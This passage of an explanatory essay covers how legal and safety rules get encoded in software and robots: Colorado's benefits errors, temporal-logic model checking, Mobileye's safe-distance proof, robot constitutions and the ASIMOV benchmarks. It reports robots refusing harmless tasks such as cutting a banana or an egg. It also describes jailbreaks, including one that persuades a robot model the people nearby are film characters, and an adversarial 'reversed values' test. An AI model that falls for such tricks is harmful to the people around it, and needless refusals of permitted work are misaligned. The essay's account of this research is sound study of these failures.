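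The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying limits on income and assets that were in neither federal nor state law. It cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, although Colorado law disqualified people with drug convictions only if a court had found that they misused food stamps. Other errors favoured applicants, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week.

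Errors like these occur even when the wording is precise, as in "twenty hours a week." The difficulty lies more in the number of rules and the way they depend on one another. Many legal rules hold unless an exception applies, and Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, explains that standard logic programming languages handle this awkwardly. A new fact often overturns a legal conclusion, but in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. A programmer who codes the general rule about drug convictions but misses the condition attached to it has encoded a different rule from the one in the law.

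The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about eligibility and benefits. County workers were supposed to review its recommendations before issuing them, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. When workers knew about an error, they sometimes entered fictitious data to get around it, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The rule about cancer patients stayed in place for two years, even though a newspaper had reported it. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

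Colorado's experience is the most realistic of the three pieces of evidence but the hardest to interpret. Nobody had a second team encode the same law, so there is nothing to compare the programs with. The release notes list the rules that somebody found to be wrong and corrected, but not how many the programmers got right. Errors that gave food stamps to ineligible people, such as some students, probably lasted longer than errors that refused them to eligible families, because only the families had a reason to complain.

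The Colorado case was also not a clean test of honest, careful translation. The contractor, EDS, did not test the system for mistakes in the policy it contained, and Colorado extended it to the whole state after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistake or inattention, which are hard to tell apart by reading the code. Texas had similar problems. A 2007 audit there found that a similar system had reached the wrong decision on food stamps in four out of six test cases. Six cases are too few to give an error rate, but the result is hard to attribute to bad luck.

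### Would a better specification settle it?

An obvious objection is that someone should have written these rules out properly before programmers implemented them. The speed-limit researchers agreed, writing that programmers' interpretations can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions such as drafting a software specification and testing rigorously.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is the best evidence for this reply, though they designed it for another purpose. They used a specification that earlier programmers had tried out, and they answered questions about it and sent corrections to everyone. Most of the programs disagreed with the reference program in fewer than one case in a thousand. Nothing in the speed-limit experiment suggests that "the letter of the law" could produce such close agreement. The comparison is rough because the two jobs were different, but a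 detailed specification plainly removes a lot of the guessing.

Lawyers and programmers can go further by working together. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, writes that the programmer must ensure that the program "faithfully captures the letter and intent of the law", which is a lot to ask of someone who isn't a lawyer. Grimmelmann describes a French project to make this easier. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority had been calculating what people owed with software in a language designed in 1990. Researchers built a new language whose programs follow the tax code section by section and clause by clause, so a tax lawyer with doubts about one clause can ask about the part of the program that corresponds to it.

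s(LAW), another language on Grimmelmann's list, produces a separate answer for each way of resolving an ambiguity. A speeding program written this way could report "1 or 600, depending on how you count" and leave the decision to someone entitled to make it.

Whoever writes the specification still has to make that decision. If the specification calls for one ticket per continuous stretch of speeding, all 52 programs will probably issue roughly the same number, and whoever wrote that line will have set the penalty. Citron objects that programmers who alter rules while coding them are in effect making policy, without the authority to do so and out of the public's sight. A specification answers her objection only if it is written by people with the authority to make policy. The speed-limit researchers warned against handing such choices to outside contractors, and they wanted the finished code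 to be open to inspection.

Programmers sometimes influence the rule itself. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. The program then matches the rule closely because officials have changed the rule to suit the program.

A narrower spread can also be misleading, because every programmer who follows a mistaken specification will reproduce its mistake. In the case of the factory arm, a specification that mentions the gripper but omits the sheet of steel would produce 52 consistent programs, all of which let the steel hit the worker. Agreement between programmers shows that they read the specification in the same way. Adding more programmers cannot establish whether the specification expresses the intent, which is a matter of validation.

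One remedy is to duplicate the specification too. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues started from two specifications, written independently in a formal language, and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote the programs. This can catch an error made in only one specification, but an error made in both would survive, as the cosine error did.

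What reviewers look at also matters. In the speed-limit experiment, the lawyer and the computer scientist checked the specification, not the students' programs. In Colorado, county workers checked the system's recommendations one at a time, which is a poor way to discover that the rule behind them is wrong. The French approach makes a third kind of review practical, in which a lawyer and a programmer compare the law with the code together.

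### When programs become cheap

Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, since 27 programs cost about 27 times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced this cost and that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

Governments have also begun using artificial intelligence to administer benefits. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one American state agency claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. After Colorado, it would be unwise to accept that claim without comparing each of the system's rules with the law.

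A language model may well make fewer typing slips than a student, but there is reason to doubt that its programs would fail independently, which matters if they are to vote. Knight and Leveson said that the independence of three specifications in an earlier experiment was "syntactic only", because the same person had written all three, though in different languages. Twenty-seven programs from one language model may likewise have different variable names but the same misunderstanding of the geometry.

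Using models from several companies instead would probably add some variety, but models trained on much the same textbooks and code might still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson had hoped to get variety by using programmers from two universities on opposite sides of the United States, but every shared fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

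## Can a formal rule and a proof guarantee that the robot keeps it?

Six of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed a million tests without a failure, but that doesn't prove they would pass the next one. Testing alone would take far longer for self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers at about one per million hours. They wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and calculated that test cars would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that they were. The testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

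A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. It requires a formal rule and a mathematical description of the machine.

### A rule with a deadline

Suppose the factory adopts this rule for its arm: always, if a person is within one metre, the arm is stopped within 0.2 seconds. Ordinary logic can describe a single moment, but it has no convenient way to express "always" or "within 0.2 seconds". *Temporal logic* adds operators for time. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic, treats the machine's behaviour as an endless sequence of states and has four main operators:

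- *always p*: *p* is true now and in every later state.
- *eventually p*: *p* is true now or in some later state.
- *next p*: *p* is true in the next state.
- *p until q*: *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true in every state before that.

Linear temporal logic puts states in order but doesn't measure the time between them, so an arm that stopped next week would satisfy "eventually stopped". As *TR2MTL* (2024), a project on translating traffic rules, points out, durations call for a richer version, such as metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators. In that logic the rule becomes:

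always ( near → eventually within 0.2 s: stopped )

Here "near" means the distance *d* is at most 1 metre, "stopped" means the speed *v* is 0, and the arrow means "if … then".

The formula looks like the English rule, but it has a hole. It requires only that, whenever someone is near, the arm will be stationary at some instant in the next 0.2 seconds. An arm that moves for 0.15 seconds, halts for an instant and moves again can keep this up for as long as the person stands there. The safety manager presumably wanted the arm to stay still until the person left, so the builder could write:

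always ( near → eventually within 0.2 s: ( stopped until not near ) )

This version is also flawed, because "until" requires the person to leave at some point, which the arm can't ensure. Logicians have a "weak until" that drops this requirement, and with it the formula roughly matches what the manager meant.

### Searching for a violation

A *model checker* is a program that takes a temporal formula and a model of a machine, and searches for any behaviour of the model that breaks the formula. The model consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, the permitted steps from one state to another, and labels showing which basic statements, such as "near", are true in each state.

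The factory arm's program applies the brake when a person comes within 1.5 metres. The arm then takes half a second to stop, including the 0.1 seconds before the brake engages. Suppose the builder models what happens from the moment the person comes that close, in steps of a tenth of a second, with distances in centimetres. Each state can lead to several others, because the person may keep walking, stand still or turn back. The builder adds a counter that starts when the person comes within a metre. A state is bad if the counter has reached 0.2 seconds and the arm is still moving.

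The checker begins with the starting states, works out every possible next state, then every state after those, and keeps a record so that it never explores the same state twice. If it runs out of new states without meeting a bad one, the model satisfies the rule. If it meets a bad one, it prints the path that led there, which engineers call a *counterexample*. For this arm it would find the following:

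| Time (s) | Distance to person (m) | Arm speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

The person is within a metre at 0.2 seconds, so the arm should have stopped by 0.4, but it is still moving. The old limit of 1.5 metres was enough to prevent contact but not to satisfy the new rule. If the builder raises it to 2 metres, the person is still 1.02 metres away at 0.3 seconds and the arm stops at 0.5, so the checker finds no violation.

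This model has at most about 8,000 states. With three people, each at a separate distance, the number rises to more than 300 million. Builders therefore simplify their models, and each simplification can remove something that matters.

### How a proved rule can disappoint

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an arm whose scanner never reports anybody satisfies the rule as the program represents it, however many people the arm hits. If the builder adds missed detections to the model, the checker will immediately find a violation, because every detector sometimes misses people and might miss the person in the case being checked. The builder can then prove at most that violations are rare.

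The model may also omit something about the real system. The model above assumes that the brake command goes out the moment the person reaches the limit. If the scanner takes ten readings a second, the person and the arm can close another 36 centimetres between readings. Braking can then begin at 1.64 metres instead of 2, and the arm takes more than 0.3 seconds to stop after the person comes within a metre. The proof for the 2-metre limit is still correct, but it applies to a scanner with no delay between readings.

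Finally, an arm that never moves obeys every formula so far. Builders usually fix this by adding a rule that requires progress, such as "always, if a part arrives, the arm eventually places it". But if someone stands beside the arm all day, it can't keep both this rule and the safety rule, and the checker will report this too. The builder has to add an assumption that people always leave eventually, and the guarantee of progress then depends on that assumption. Cars have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car on a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and that forbidding it to get into such a position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

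### A proved distance between cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, aimed to prove that a car will never cause an accident, having given up on proving that it will never be in one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalises an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It starts from five common-sense rules, the first of which is "Do not hit someone from behind".

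To apply that rule, a car needs to know how much room to leave. The worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. Let *u* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. Let *ρ* be the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during it, *b* the least braking that the rear car then applies, and *B* the greatest braking of the front car. The safe distance is:

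*d* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

(or zero, if this comes out negative). The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². Before braking, the rear car covers up to 10.4 metres and reaches up to 21.5 metres per second. The front car needs at least 25 metres to stop. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, it needs at most another 57.8 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, it needs at most another 38.5 metres, and the safe distance is about 24 metres.

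The proof is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks below the safe distance, the rear car must respond and brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of *d*, it can't hit the front car while doing this, so the same argument applies to the next stretch of driving. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than *B*.

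This proof holds for a gap of 43 metres or 24, and the builder chooses which to use. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,500 with the shorter one, which is a good reason to assume braking of 6 m/s². But if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that relied on the 24-metre gap will hit the stationary car in front at about 45 kilometres per hour.

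Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness, and write that regulators should set them. If *B* were infinite, for instance, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the 43-metre distance would grow to 68 metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a separate formal verification of the model, with theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions. It treats the two situations in isolation, assuming that a car must stop completely and change gear to switch between them.

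### Traffic law as formulas

German traffic law has a similar rule about distance. In the translation given by *SanDRA* (2025), a system for checking the driving decisions of language models, the gap "must generally be large enough" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* pairs this sentence with a formula almost identical to Mobileye's, except that the rear car holds a constant speed during its reaction time. With the figures above and braking at 4 m/s², this gives 35 metres instead of 43. The quoted sentence doesn't mention acceleration, so it doesn't determine which formula is right. The distance formula also has no equivalent of "generally", so somebody would have to write the exceptions separately.

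Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They put rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic and evaluated the formulas on a public dataset. *TR2MTL* lists other rules that researchers have formalised by hand, including those for motorways, intersections and overtaking.

Formalising the rules can be useful even before anyone builds a car that follows them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes combining the formal versions of several rules in one model, so that a checker can look for conflicts that a person reading the rules one at a time could easily miss.

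### Machines that rank harms

Some researchers have tried to formalise rules about choosing between harms, which come closer to Asimov's laws. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) designed a component that sits between a military drone's control system and its weapons. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. In their simulations, the control system tried to attack every enemy it identified, and the governor allowed or blocked each attack.

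The governor permits an attack only if the drone has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies and at least one active rule requires the attack. It then searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least harm to civilians and their buildings. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, because a prohibition covered targets near cultural landmarks. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

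What happened to the taxi depended on a table of permitted damage. The mission was rated 2 for importance on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table permits a low level of civilian harm at 2 and none at 1. Arkin and colleagues described the table's values as purely hypothetical, but an army that used the governor would need real ones. It would also need a machine that could tell soldiers from civilians and report how certain it was, which they named as a major assumption. They demonstrated the governor in simulated scenarios but did not prove that it always works.

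When the technology writer Paul Hyman looked into whether the US Department of Defense would use the governor, Arkin told him, "You have to ask them." Arkin later told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" version for health care.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) did produce proofs in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They began with a small robot that Winfield and others had built with a *consequence engine*. Before each move, the engine simulated the robot's available actions and picked out those with the least bad outcomes for people. In laboratory trials, other small robots played humans heading for a hole, and the robot could save them by getting in their way. It always saved a single "human", but when two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

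A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in software and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in a single step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They could not prove that the humans never fell in, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove a narrower claim, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen in.

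A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one human never fell into the hole and the second fell in 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its goal, and this put the hole between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues attribute the large difference between these figures and the laboratory results mainly to the crudeness of the grid.

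They also checked the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, such as "human falls in hole" or "robot collides", for a total of 65,536 cases. The checker confirmed that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

The last result is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the grid. But it covers only the engine's choices given its predictions, which come from a simulator that may be wrong. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can lead the robot into a position where every option is bad. Its builders also supply its priorities, and the same method could verify an engine that ranked the robot above the human.

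### Letting a language model write the formula

Most people who ask for safety rules can't write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate for them. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models, with one run each, and their own much smaller translator, which can run on board a robot. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

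| Translator | Robot errands | Unfamiliar nested formulas | Mine rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The rover follows a fixed list of command types, which probably explains the high scores. But a score of 97.2% still means that about 17 of the 599 test commands were turned into wrong formulas, and the rover's jobs include setting explosives. A controller built from a wrong formula would be proven correct only in the sense that it follows that formula.

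The small translator can choose only permitted symbols, so it always produces a valid formula. But as Schön and colleagues note, a valid formula can still differ in meaning from the intended one. Restricting output in this way has had mixed effects on accuracy. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of about 5%, while in *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) a model did better when it was only shown the grammar than when the software enforced it.

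Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, examined the errors models make in this kind of translation. They gave six somewhat older models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy on the first attempt ranged from 63% to 83%. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times. In 23 cases, the formula could be true while the system was violating the requirement.

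One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. The models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical translation amounted to "always, if neither condition holds, the override is allowed". That is true, but it doesn't forbid the override when either condition holds. The same mistake with the factory arm would turn "the arm may move except when a person is near" into "if nobody is near, the arm may move". The arm could then move next to people and still satisfy the formula.

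"Unless" can also be misread. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, found that a model treated it as a plain "if not" when the requirement meant "until". In the rule "the arm stays stopped unless the operator presses reset", "until" would let the arm start work after one press of the button, whereas "if not" would let it move only while the operator holds the button down.

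A translator must also connect the words to the robot's own list of objects and actions. For the arm, this means connecting "person" to a particular scanner signal. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with sentences in which, for example, "long chair" stood for an object the robot knew as a bench. The best system got the logical structure of every sentence right, but only 46% to 60% of its complete formulas were correct. The language models it used are now old, so current ones may well do better.

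Few of these results come from testing a rule like "within one metre, stopped within 0.2 seconds". According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most research on translation has used simple true-or-false statements and avoided measured signals, physical units and numerical limits.

### Checking the formula with people

Verification can settle whether a model of the arm ever breaks a formula, whether two formulas conflict, and whether a limit of 1.5 metres is enough, and it can cover more cases than any tester could try. Someone still has to ask the people who wanted the rule whether one metre is the right distance, whether a car should count on braking at 4 m/s² or 6, and whether a momentary halt counts as "stopped", because verification can't settle those questions. Someone also has to compare the model with the factory floor, preferably by running the real arm.

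The accuracy figures for language models depend on validation too, since someone had to decide what each sentence means before writing its reference formula. A new safety rule has no reference formula, and the safety manager may be unable to read the formula the model proposes. Newcomb and Ochoa had the models explain their formulas in English, which helped, but a model that has misread a rule can produce a convincing explanation of the wrong formula. They also recommend software that draws a formula as a timeline. English, Walker and colleagues pair each formula in their tests with one sequence of events that satisfies it and one that breaks it, and a manager could judge examples like these without knowing logic.

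Some researchers have proposed comparing a machine's ethical decisions with those an ethicist would make in the same dilemmas. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls this an "ethical Turing test". The test checks the priorities that Dennis and colleagues had to take as given, but ethicists often disagree, and a builder can choose which ones to ask.

All these methods rely on examples, so they can miss cases, just as testing can. Proof was supposed to remove that weakness. A manager who sees a timeline of the arm moving in 0.15-second bursts beside a worker will reject the formula. But if nobody thinks to draw that timeline, the manager may approve the formula, and the model checker will then confirm that the arm complies with it.

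## Does it help if the robot can read the rule itself?

In 2009, roboticists said they didn't build Asimov's laws into their machines because the laws were "in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote the remark and point out that builders can now use the English directly. They can give a language model the rule, describe an action and ask whether it breaks the rule. They don't have to write a formula for "harm" or list the harmful actions in advance.

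If the robot reads the rule itself, builders don't write a formal version, so a model checker has nothing to check and they have to rely on tests. The rules are usually written as a *robot constitution*, a plain-language list for the model that directs the robot. Builders can put the list in the instructions that accompany every request to the model, or use it in training, after which the model no longer needs to see it.

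### A constitution in the instructions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a constitution in the instructions of robots in four office buildings. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe how 53 one-armed robots practised on whatever objects they found there over seven months, to collect data for robot learning. The robots chose their own tasks, and one person typically supervised three to five of them. Each robot repeated the same cycle:

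1. The robot drives up to a desk or counter. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes the scene and lists some of the objects in it.
2. A language model receives this description together with the constitution, and proposes tasks for the robot.
3. In a separate request, a language model receives the constitution again, along with the proposed tasks. It either assigns each task to a method (a scripted movement, a trained controller or a person with a remote control) or rejects the task and gives a reason.
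4. Ordinary software picks one of the accepted tasks at random and starts it.

The constitution had nine rules. Three adapted Asimov's laws, and three banned tasks involving living things, sharp objects and electrical objects. Two more described the robot's limits: it had only one arm and should lift nothing heavier than a book. The last required it to follow a human command if there was one. The model rejected a proposed task of cutting paper with scissors, citing the rule on sharp objects, and rejected lifting a fire extinguisher because it was too heavy. Without a language model, a programmer would have had to list each sharp or heavy object.

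Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution in five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, such as knives, lifelike toy animals and people. Without the constitution, only 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the checking step were safe and feasible. With the constitution in both steps, 25 of 30 were, though this still left one task in six unsafe or infeasible.

The check did less well in ordinary scenes. Across 64 of them, the model proposed 259 tasks, and people judged 31 unsuitable. The check rejected 17 of the 31 and let 14 through. All 14 were tasks for a person with a remote control, who refused to do them. The check also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. Ahn and colleagues warn that putting a rule in a model's instructions "does not guarantee" that the model will follow it.

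### A constitution in training

The other approach comes from chatbots. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to train a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, without asking people to label harmful answers.

For the factory arm, the method would work roughly as follows. The builder gives a language model a situation: a worker is leaning over the conveyor, and the supervisor wants the parts to keep moving. The model drafts a plan to swing the arm past him at full speed. The builder's software then gives the model its own draft with a principle such as "do not put people at risk", and prompts it to criticize the draft. The model's criticism is that the arm would pass close to the worker's head. The software prompts it to revise the plan, and in the new version the arm waits until he steps back. The software saves the situation with the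 revised plan and discards the draft.

After many thousands of such cases, the builder trains the model on the saved pairs. The model then tends to propose waiting straight away, even if the principle isn't in its instructions. In a further stage, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The builder uses these choices to train a scoring program, and uses its scores to train the assistant.

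The method was partly meant to make the principles behind a model's behaviour more transparent, and it does, since anyone can read a short list. But it is much harder to see how those principles have changed the model, as it was with the trained arm, and the method shares the arm's other weaknesses. The quality of the criticism is also limited by the ability of the model that writes it. If the model misses the sheet of steel sticking out of the gripper, the revised plan won't account for it, and training will reinforce the mistake.

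### How well do models judge?

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, called ASIMOV to measure how often a model's judgement of an action agrees with people's. It covers what they call semantic safety, the common-sense precautions that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

The researchers couldn't put real children next to dangerous robots, so they made up the scenes. They started with a photograph of a home or office. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested an addition that would make the scene riskier, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. In one case, the added object was a chainsaw. A demolition robot might be fine using it to cut the leg off a table,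 but a robot butler clearing the dishes should leave it alone.

A second set of questions came from American hospital records. Gemini turned reports of about 338,000 injuries from 2023 into short scenes told by the person about to be hurt, such as a man slicing carrots who might forget to use the guard. A third set consisted of dilemmas, some from science fiction. People voted on the right answers to about half of the 2,273 questions set aside for testing.

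The pictures mattered less than intended because the text of a question often gave away the answer. Sermanet and colleagues therefore wrote some questions by hand that could not be answered without the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the picture shows.

Next, they compared 339 constitutions. People wrote some, including Asimov's laws and a version of the Hippocratic oath. Gemini wrote others by generating a rule to prevent each bad instruction, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", and combining the rules. It also amended constitutions by repeatedly describing a case in which a rule gave the wrong result and adding an exception. For Asimov's First Law, it described a robot surgeon that refused to operate because cutting a patient is an injury, so it amended the law to refer to minimising harm.

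Each constitution took the test twice. In the second run, the instructions told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still strictly follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people, normal run | Agreement with people, good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
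| Two-line "Good Person" rules, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 science fiction rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues emphasise the 84.3% average of the two figures in the bottom row. This is about 26 percentage points higher than the 58.6% average without a constitution, but nearly all of the gain comes from the reversed run. In the normal run, which is closer to how an honest builder would use the model, the gain is about four points.

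Even those four points are uncertain. With a constitution, the model had to judge whether an action violated the rules. Without one, it had to judge whether the action was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question that puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. Some of the score of the best of 339 constitutions will also be due to luck. On the injury questions alone, Asimov's laws slightly lowered Gemini's score and slightly raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but differences of a point or two mean little in a set of only 319 questions.

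The reversed run is limited because it only tests a villain that follows the rules it has promised to obey. Long, specific constitutions do well because a model can follow a rule like "do not exit the fenced area" without judging what is good or evil. But a longer constitution would not help if the model ignored it.

Long constitutions also have drawbacks. The top-scoring one has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel, and the model has to process all of them before it can judge an action. Few safety managers would read it carefully. More amendments don't always help either. In the normal run, the score for Asimov's laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5% after ten rounds, although each amendment was supposed to fix a mistake.

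In a live trial, the model checked camera images of a table and flagged instructions that broke its constitution. It allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife but objected when a hand was on the board instead. Another time, it rejected cutting the banana because its rules protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a lack of common sense, but not the egg refusal, since people disagree about eating animals.

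### Harder tests

These scores come from models that are now old, and the tests have changed too. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and rules about a particular robot's body, such as "My per-arm payload is 10kg". According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, the results showed that models understood danger better in text than in video, that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot's body, and that the smaller models that fit on board a robot scored lower than large ones in data centres.

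Both versions mainly test what a model would say about a danger. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026, comes closer to testing what the model would do. According to Digital Trends' *Google's new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, it tests whether a robot refuses a risky action or asks a person for help. *ARC* calls this test necessary but insufficient, because passing it doesn't determine what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

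In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of rule following don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. A robot might obey "do not touch sharp objects" whenever it sees a knife but still pick up a broken glass. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences, where a step that looks harmless may cause trouble later.

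In November 2026, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark for how well robotics models resist jailbreaks. A *jailbreak* is a message that tricks a model into doing what its rules forbid, for example by persuading it that the people in front of it are characters in a film. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports Google's own figure of 99.5% resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon. A robot in a public place will meet people who have time to keep trying. If 99.5% resistance meant that each attempt had an independent 1 in 200 chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 140 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so the number could be much higher or lower.

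### Why the brake stays in ordinary code

None of these builders relies on the language model alone to limit how hard the robot pushes. Ahn and colleagues' robots stopped whenever the force on their joints passed a fixed threshold, regardless of the model's output, and each had a physical stop button. A person kept the robots in sight unless the work area was barricaded, and staff removed unsafe objects from the rooms beforehand, even though the constitution already prohibited interacting with them.

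Speed is one reason. The factory arm's programmed brake engages within 0.1 seconds, so the arm has to trigger it when a person is 1.4 metres away. If a language model first took one second to assess the camera image, the arm and the person could close 3.96 metres in the 1.1 seconds before the brake engaged, and another 1.04 metres while the arm braked. The arm would therefore have to react to anyone within 5 metres, which would include everybody on many factory floors. A smaller onboard model would answer faster, but the ASIMOV-2.0 results suggest that its judgments would be worse.

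A force limit is also a narrow rule, like a cash machine's withdrawal limit, and conventional code handles such rules well. Telling the robot that it's on a film set won't change the limit, because the code that checks it doesn't take messages as input.

Google's newer robots can use a model to detect when a person comes near, and stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and says no single slice is a perfect barrier.

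The language model is still useful because the force threshold also misses some dangers. A robot can stay well under every force limit while slowly handing someone a knife blade-first or offering peanuts to a guest with an allergy.

### When the written rules run out

Several companies now publish the rules that are supposed to govern their general-purpose models. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. Both are written in ordinary language, so different readers may apply them differently, as with the speeding law that 52 students turned into 52 programs.

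*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a test of twelve leading models, using more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model had to put one value before another. Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the written specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The researchers attributed these problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

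Comparing models' answers is therefore an easy way to find weak spots in a constitution. A factory could give its rules to several models, describe a few thousand situations, and ask the safety manager to review the ones on which the models disagree. Like N-version programming, this method misses any error that the models share.

The study also found consistent differences between families of models, even when their training aims were similar. When a specification leaves a question open, a model's answer depends on the tendencies it acquired in training. A park robot with a language model would decide at once whether Hart's toy cars count as vehicles, but its decision would depend on which company's model it used.

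### Understanding a rule and obeying it

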